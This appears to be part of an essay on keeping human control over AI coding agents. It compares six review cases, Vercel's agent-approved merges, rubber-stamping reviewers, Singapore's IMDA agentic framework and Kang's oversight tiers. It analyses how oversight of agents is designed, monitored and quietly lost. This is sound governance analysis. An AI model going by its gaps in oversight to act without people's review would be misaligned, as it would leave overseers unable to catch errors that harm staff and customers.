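| Case | Has read it | Can explain it | Has enough evidence | Was involved from the start | Can refuse or reverse it |
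|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | No | The rule, but not the change | Yes, because a wrong word does little harm | Only by writing the rule | Yes, within minutes |
| Payroll | No | No | No, because the tests may repeat the agent's mistakes | Yes, but only by making the request | Can correct the pay later, but not the rent someone couldn't pay |
| Forwarding | No | No | No | Yes, but only by making the request | Yes, until the merge |
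| Steel | Yes | Its strength, but perhaps not every design choice | Only if the check includes the loads | No | Yes, until someone builds it |
| Threshold | No | The threshold, but not the change | Only if someone keeps checking what gets through | No | Can lower the threshold, but doesn't see the change in time |
| Quota | Skimmed it | No | No | No | On paper |

Requiring people to read everything is excessive for a spelling correction, and a reviewer with a quota can evade the rule by scrolling to the bottom and claiming to have read it all. Some companies have already dropped the requirement for simple changes. Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026), in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, describe a codebase at Vercel, a web-hosting company, that gets more than 400 pull requests a week. An agent reviews and merges 58% of them without human review, and the average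 time to merge has fallen from 29 hours to 10.9. The codebase contains documentation and marketing pages, where a human approver might add very little, but also the sign-up flow, where a mistake could matter more.

Unlike the manager in the threshold case, the people who tested Vercel's threshold can explain why they trusted it. Vercel first had its agent classify changes as low or high risk without acting on the result, and spent about three weeks adjusting the agent's instructions until its classifications agreed well enough with people's judgement. Then engineers could see the labels and flag wrong ones. The agent started approving low-risk changes only after that, and high-risk ones still need a person. If people stopped checking the agent, they could give up control without deciding to, because the code and the model behind the agent would keep changing.

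The payroll programmer could also rely on the program without reading it if they had better evidence. They could run the program alongside the old system for two months and compare every payslip. They would have to test rare events such as parental leave separately, since none might occur in those months.

Of the six cases, forwarding an unread change to a colleague is the clearest example of giving up control, but the developer assigned the task and can still withdraw the change. The colleague may also assume that the developer has read it, much as each of the two firms in the Hyatt case thought the other had done the engineering. Telling the colleague that nobody has read the change would at least prevent that misunderstanding.

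The steel engineer breaks the rules on responsible charge by getting involved only at the end, but hasn't necessarily given up control. An engineer who works out the loads independently and recalculates the connection's strength would notice if it were too weak, and could refuse to seal the drawing. Someone who only checks that the drawing looks complete would miss the problem.

A manager took the means of deciding away from the reviewer with a quota. Even careful people review superficially when the consequences of missing a defect feel remote, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). In the survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produce. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns against putting people in the process "merely to absorb liability". Whoever set the quota should answer for it first, though the reviewer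 can fairly take some blame for never telling anyone the reviews weren't real.

### On call for 5,000 lines

Programmers can find their own limit with a question from *I still care about the code*: would they release 5,000 lines of code if they were on call and had to get up at night to fix a failure? The article notes that most teams worry even about letting bots merge routine library updates. Its minimum standard is that programmers stay on top of the test code.

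This works because the person who makes the decision also deals with the consequences. It makes people consider how they would fix the code as well as whether it has errors, since someone who can't explain the code will struggle to repair it.

But only some faults wake people up. An alarm will go off if the shop's website crashes, but none would have gone off when the shop charged its members €80. A payroll program could underpay everyone by 1% for months without waking the engineer. For silent defects, it would be better to imagine phoning each affected person to explain what happened.

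### When managers accept the risk

Sometimes the people in charge knowingly choose to let code go unread. In *--dangerously-skip-reading-code*, the programmer facundo_olano (2026) considers what engineers could do if their company ordered them to maximise speed or their use of agents. His first suggestion is to move the rigour into specifications and tests.

When readers discussed the post in May 2026, facundo_olano clarified that he wasn't recommending this method. Whenever he used AI to write code, he gave up some understanding of the system and some stability in return for speed. He didn't think this was always a bad trade, but wanted people to keep reminding themselves that they were making it.

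A manager who makes that trade can answer for it if they know what could go wrong. For example, a manager might make an informed decision that nobody will read the code for internal charts, knowing that a wrong chart would waste an afternoon. Saying "We accept the risks of AI" isn't an informed decision because it doesn't identify any risks. Managers who can't program depend on their engineers for this information, and engineers who are ordered to use agents have a reason to play the risks down.

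Managers can accept risks to the company, but not on behalf of customers who don't know about them. In the same discussion, the commenter rspeele imagined an image-resizing service with a bug that shows one customer a thumbnail of another's private document. Fixing the bug quickly wouldn't make the document private again or the customers less angry, so being able to reverse a change isn't always enough control.

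The manager also has to take the blame for the choice. If engineers must merge unread code but, under the handbook, are still accountable for every approval, the manager has made the decision and left them to answer for it. Another commenter, dapperdrake, thought that companies used to spread liability among many engineers, but that it now stays with whoever authorised the language models. That would be fairer, but people below the manager can rely on it only if the order is recorded. At the company that doubled its output, everyone at least knew that the chief technology officer had set the target.

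### Singapore's framework

MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced government guidance for organisations that use agents. The current version, from May, is IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA, the agency responsible, accepts that people can't continuously oversee everything agents do. It recommends human approval for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible (such as payments or permanent deletions) or unusual (such as an agent opening a database it doesn't need for its work).

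In one of IMDA's examples, Dayos, an automation company, sorted its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether people could undo it, and whether they could realistically check each step. For 60% of requests, such as password resets, an AI agent acts without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample later. For 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. Agents don't handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. Dayos counts requests for access as fully reversible, which seems too generous because someone wrongly given access can copy files before the next audit.

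IMDA's approach suits the spelling correction and is particularly useful for the reviewer with a quota. It recommends tracking how often people reject or change what agents propose, and how quickly they respond, because rare rejections and quick responses can be signs of rubber-stamping. It also warns that people who vibe code may lack the expertise to review the result. Few teams may have the records to track rejections and response times, since only 20% of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* reported logging or auditing what agents did.

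A low rejection rate can also mean that the agent is good. If 98 of 100 changes are right, a perfect reviewer rejects only two. A company could tell careful reviewers from careless ones by adding a few known faults to the changes they review, as mutation testing adds faults to code to check its tests.

The framework works less well when someone approves the work too late or with too little knowledge. A superficial final check would satisfy the advice to have a person approve high-stakes actions, so the steel connection could still pass. The forwarded change could pass as soon as the colleague clicked "approve". IMDA suggests letting people edit an agent's plan before it starts, but only as one form of approval. Its examples of high-stakes actions include making payments but not writing the code that calculates them. A company could therefore ask someone to approve the monthly payroll run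 when they should have examined the program.

### Kang's oversight tiers

Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, proposes sorting programming tasks into three tiers, mainly for banks and other regulated companies:

- **Tier 1:** a person approves the approach before the agent writes any code, and approves the result before release.
- **Tier 2:** the agent writes and tests the code alone, and a person approves the release.
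- **Tier 3:** the agent's work goes out automatically, and people step in only if monitoring finds a problem.

A fixed procedure assigns the tier by applying these rules in order:

1. Code for functions that regulators consider strategic, such as credit approval, goes to Tier 1.
2. Code that directly affects customer-facing systems goes to Tier 2.
3. Code that supports those systems indirectly also goes to Tier 2 if it involves personal data or if the company couldn't withdraw it without harming customers.
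4. If the classification is too uncertain, the task goes to Tier 1.
5. Code connected to a strategic function goes to Tier 1 or 2, depending on how direct the connection is.
6. Everything else goes to Tier 3.

Tier 1 is close to responsible charge, because a person takes part before and after the agent does. But the procedure for assigning tiers gets two of the six cases the wrong way round. A spelling correction on a page that customers use needs a person's approval. A payroll program for a company's own staff is internal, so unless it is connected to a strategic function, it goes to Tier 3, where nobody has to look at it. This is presumably a slip, since Kang says Tier 3 is for tasks that are low-risk in every respect, but a company that programmed the rules as written would get this result.

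The order of the rules also contradicts Kang's claim that making a task riskier under the scheme never reduces its oversight. An internal task with an uncertain classification goes to Tier 1, but an equally uncertain task that directly affects customers goes only to Tier 2, because the procedure reaches the rule about customers first.

Kang estimates that the tiers would preserve about 91% of the speed agents have without oversight. This assumes that 70% of tasks are in Tier 3 and run at 98% of full speed, 20% are in Tier 2 at 85%, and 10% are in Tier 1 at 55%. Kang had no data from companies using the scheme.

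The scheme doesn't let an agent approve its own work, but Tier 3 does allow automated approval under rules that people set earlier. Companies can also move a type of task to a lower tier after at least 20 releases in a row without problems, if people reject fewer than 5% of the changes and compliance staff agree. Twenty clean releases are weak evidence, because even if each release had a 5% chance of going visibly wrong, there would be a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that all 20 were clean.

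The rejection rate is a bigger problem, because Kang treats a low rate as a reason to reduce oversight, whereas IMDA treats it as a possible warning that oversight has already failed. A reviewer with a quota rejects almost nothing, which would help a task qualify for a tier with no reviewer. Kang recommends tracking how long reviews take, which might expose the problem, but doesn't make it a condition for moving a task to a tier with less oversight.
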